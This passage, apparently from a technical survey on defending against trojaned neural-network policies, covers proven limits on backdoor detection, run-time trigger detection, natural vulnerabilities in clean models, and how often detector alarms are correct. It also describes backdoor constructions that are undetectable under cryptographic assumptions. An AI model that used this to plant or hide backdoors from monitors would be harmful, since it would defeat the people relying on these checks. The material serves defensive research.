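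The constructions also differ in what the attacker gains. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that one of the 2022 trojans, which even defenders with full access cannot detect, gives its owner no special power. Somebody without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. Their own construction does give the owner an advantage, under standard cryptographic assumptions, by making two very different inputs produce unusually similar outputs. In a policy, this might hide a change in the input that should alter the action, but it would not let the attacker choose the action.

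Another limit holds regardless of computing power. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves that no detector can work against every possible way of altering the training data unless the set of possible training examples is very small. For images of handwritten digits, achieving a 10% error rate would require at least 10⁹⁴² training examples, even if the detector could inspect all of them and knew exactly what clean data looked like.

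Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still succeed in specific scenarios, provided that the detector assumes something about the attacker. A classifier trained on reference policies implicitly assumes that the attacker's trojans resemble those in its training set. The theorem also treats training examples as independent, but observations within an episode are dependent, so the theorem's numbers do not transfer directly to policies.

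### Why a triggered observation changes the problem

The prospects are better at run time, because the detector eventually receives the trigger itself. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case as a game. The attacker starts with a function that gives yes-or-no answers. The attacker is given a randomly chosen input as the trigger, then alters the function so that its answer changes for the trigger and for at most a small share ε of ordinary inputs. The defender receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and must decide which.

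If the defender has unlimited computing time, its lowest achievable error rate is roughly proportional to *d*ε, up to the 50% of random guessing. Here *d* is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible the possible functions are by the largest number of inputs for which they can produce every combination of answers. If *d* is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, *d*ε is 0.001, so the defender should nearly always win.

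The defender's winning strategy is to predict the function's answer for the given input from its answers on other inputs, repeat this with fresh samples and take a majority vote. The defender raises an alarm if the vote disagrees with the function's actual answer. PolicyGuard works similarly, comparing each action with those the policy took in clean episodes.

This guarantee requires the trigger to be random, because an attacker who could choose it freely could make detection impossible. The defender's computing time also matters. Christiano and colleagues proved, again under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defender can win reliably for a very general class of functions.

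### Clean policies with weaknesses of their own

An untampered network can also have exploitable flaws. Reese and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that has learned to associate cows with grassy backgrounds. The TrojAI programme called such flaws natural trojans, although its evaluators came to prefer "natural vulnerabilities" because nobody planted them.

A policy could acquire a similar flaw. Suppose that walls of a certain colour usually stood beside open floor during training, and let *C* be 1 when that colour is in view. A clean policy might then have the logits

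forward = 1 − 4*L* + 3*C*, turn = 2*L*

When lava is ahead, this policy moves forward 0.7% of the time without the colour and 12% of the time with it. The derivative of its forward logit with respect to *C* is 3, so a Jacobian-based detector might flag it. This would be a false positive, but the policy would still be unsafe near walls of that colour.

The evaluators looked for natural vulnerabilities by identifying clean models that at least half of the teams' detectors misclassified. In nine of the first 12 rounds, such models made up 4% to 14% of the clean models. They had often undergone stronger training against adversarial examples than other clean models, but this pattern did not hold in every round.

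To test whether clean models had trigger-like weaknesses, the evaluators searched for small patches that made traffic-sign classifiers fail. Some patches found on trojaned models were the planted triggers. After excluding those, the evaluators found that the rest worked about equally well on clean and trojaned models. No small patch on a sign succeeded more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. The evaluators concluded that natural vulnerabilities were real but weaker than planted trojans, and did not appear to have distorted the programme's scores. All of this evidence comes from image and text models, so the rate of such vulnerabilities in policies is unknown.

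False alarms can also come from harmless differences in training. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a weight-based detector for language models that initially flagged two of six clean models. Both were trained with an unusually low learning rate, the setting that controls how much each training step changes the weights. Rescaling the weight changes removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught every trojaned model in that test.

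Pichler and colleagues observe that almost all defences are evaluated only on trojaned models, without a false positive rate for clean ones. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) is an exception, and reports that its detector raised false alarms on 12 of 48 clean image classifiers. The automatic repair that followed each alarm reduced the classifier's accuracy by 2.7 percentage points on average.

### How many alarms are correct

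Most alarms can be false when triggers are rare, just as when few policies in a repository are trojaned. At its best in competitive games, BehaviorGuard caught 92% of triggered episodes while flagging 1% of clean ones. Suppose that one episode in 1,000 contains the trigger. In 100,000 episodes, 100 are triggered and the detector catches 92 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean episodes. The share of alarms that are correct is

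92 / (92 + 999) ≈ 8%

The result depends heavily on how common the trigger is.

| Episodes with the trigger | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

The top row matches the balance in Yu and colleagues' test, which used 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered episodes. A test of that size also leaves the false positive rate uncertain. Ten false alarms in 1,000 clean episodes are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 1.8%, so the 8% share of correct alarms could be between 5% and 16%. BehaviorGuard's default threshold flags about 5% of clean runs, so at most 2% of its alarms would be correct.

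Half of the alarms would be correct only if the false positive rate fell to about 0.09% with no loss of true positives. Confirming a rate that low would take more than 3,000 clean episodes with no false alarms.

Counting alarms would not reveal whether the policy is trojaned either. In 1,000 episodes, a clean policy would produce 10 alarms on average and the trojaned one 10.9. Either count would typically vary by about three by chance. The defender would need nearly 50,000 episodes before the expected difference reached two standard deviations, and would also have to know the false positive rate almost exactly.

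### Adding a second check

A second check can make alarms much more reliable if it makes different mistakes. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first check and their errors are independent. Of the 1,091 alarms in 100,000 episodes, it would confirm about 85 of the 92 correct ones and 10 of the 999 false ones. About 89% of the confirmed alarms would then be correct. However, requiring both checks to agree would reduce the share of triggered episodes caught from 92% to 85%.

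The benefit shrinks quickly if the detectors share mistakes. If the second detector confirmed half of the false alarms, only 14% of the confirmed alarms would be correct. Drift scores and activation monitors could easily share mistakes because both compare the policy with its clean runs. An unfamiliar but harmless opponent might set off both.

TrojAI provides some evidence that different detectors complement each other. In one image classification round, Reese and colleagues combined detectors from three teams and reached a cross-entropy of 0.148, compared with 0.233 for the best combination from a single team. In a language round with two teams, the figures were 0.203 and 0.280. But different detectors can also make the same mistakes, as with the clean models that at least half of the teams misclassified.

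A check based on returns would probably share fewer mistakes with a drift score. The defender could replay the opponent's moves from a flagged episode and see whether the policy's cumulative reward collapses. Guo and colleagues use the same signal to search for triggers. This check would not flag an unfamiliar opponent that changes the policy's actions without making it lose. The defender would replay only about 11 of every 1,000 episodes, so this check could take much longer per episode than the first.
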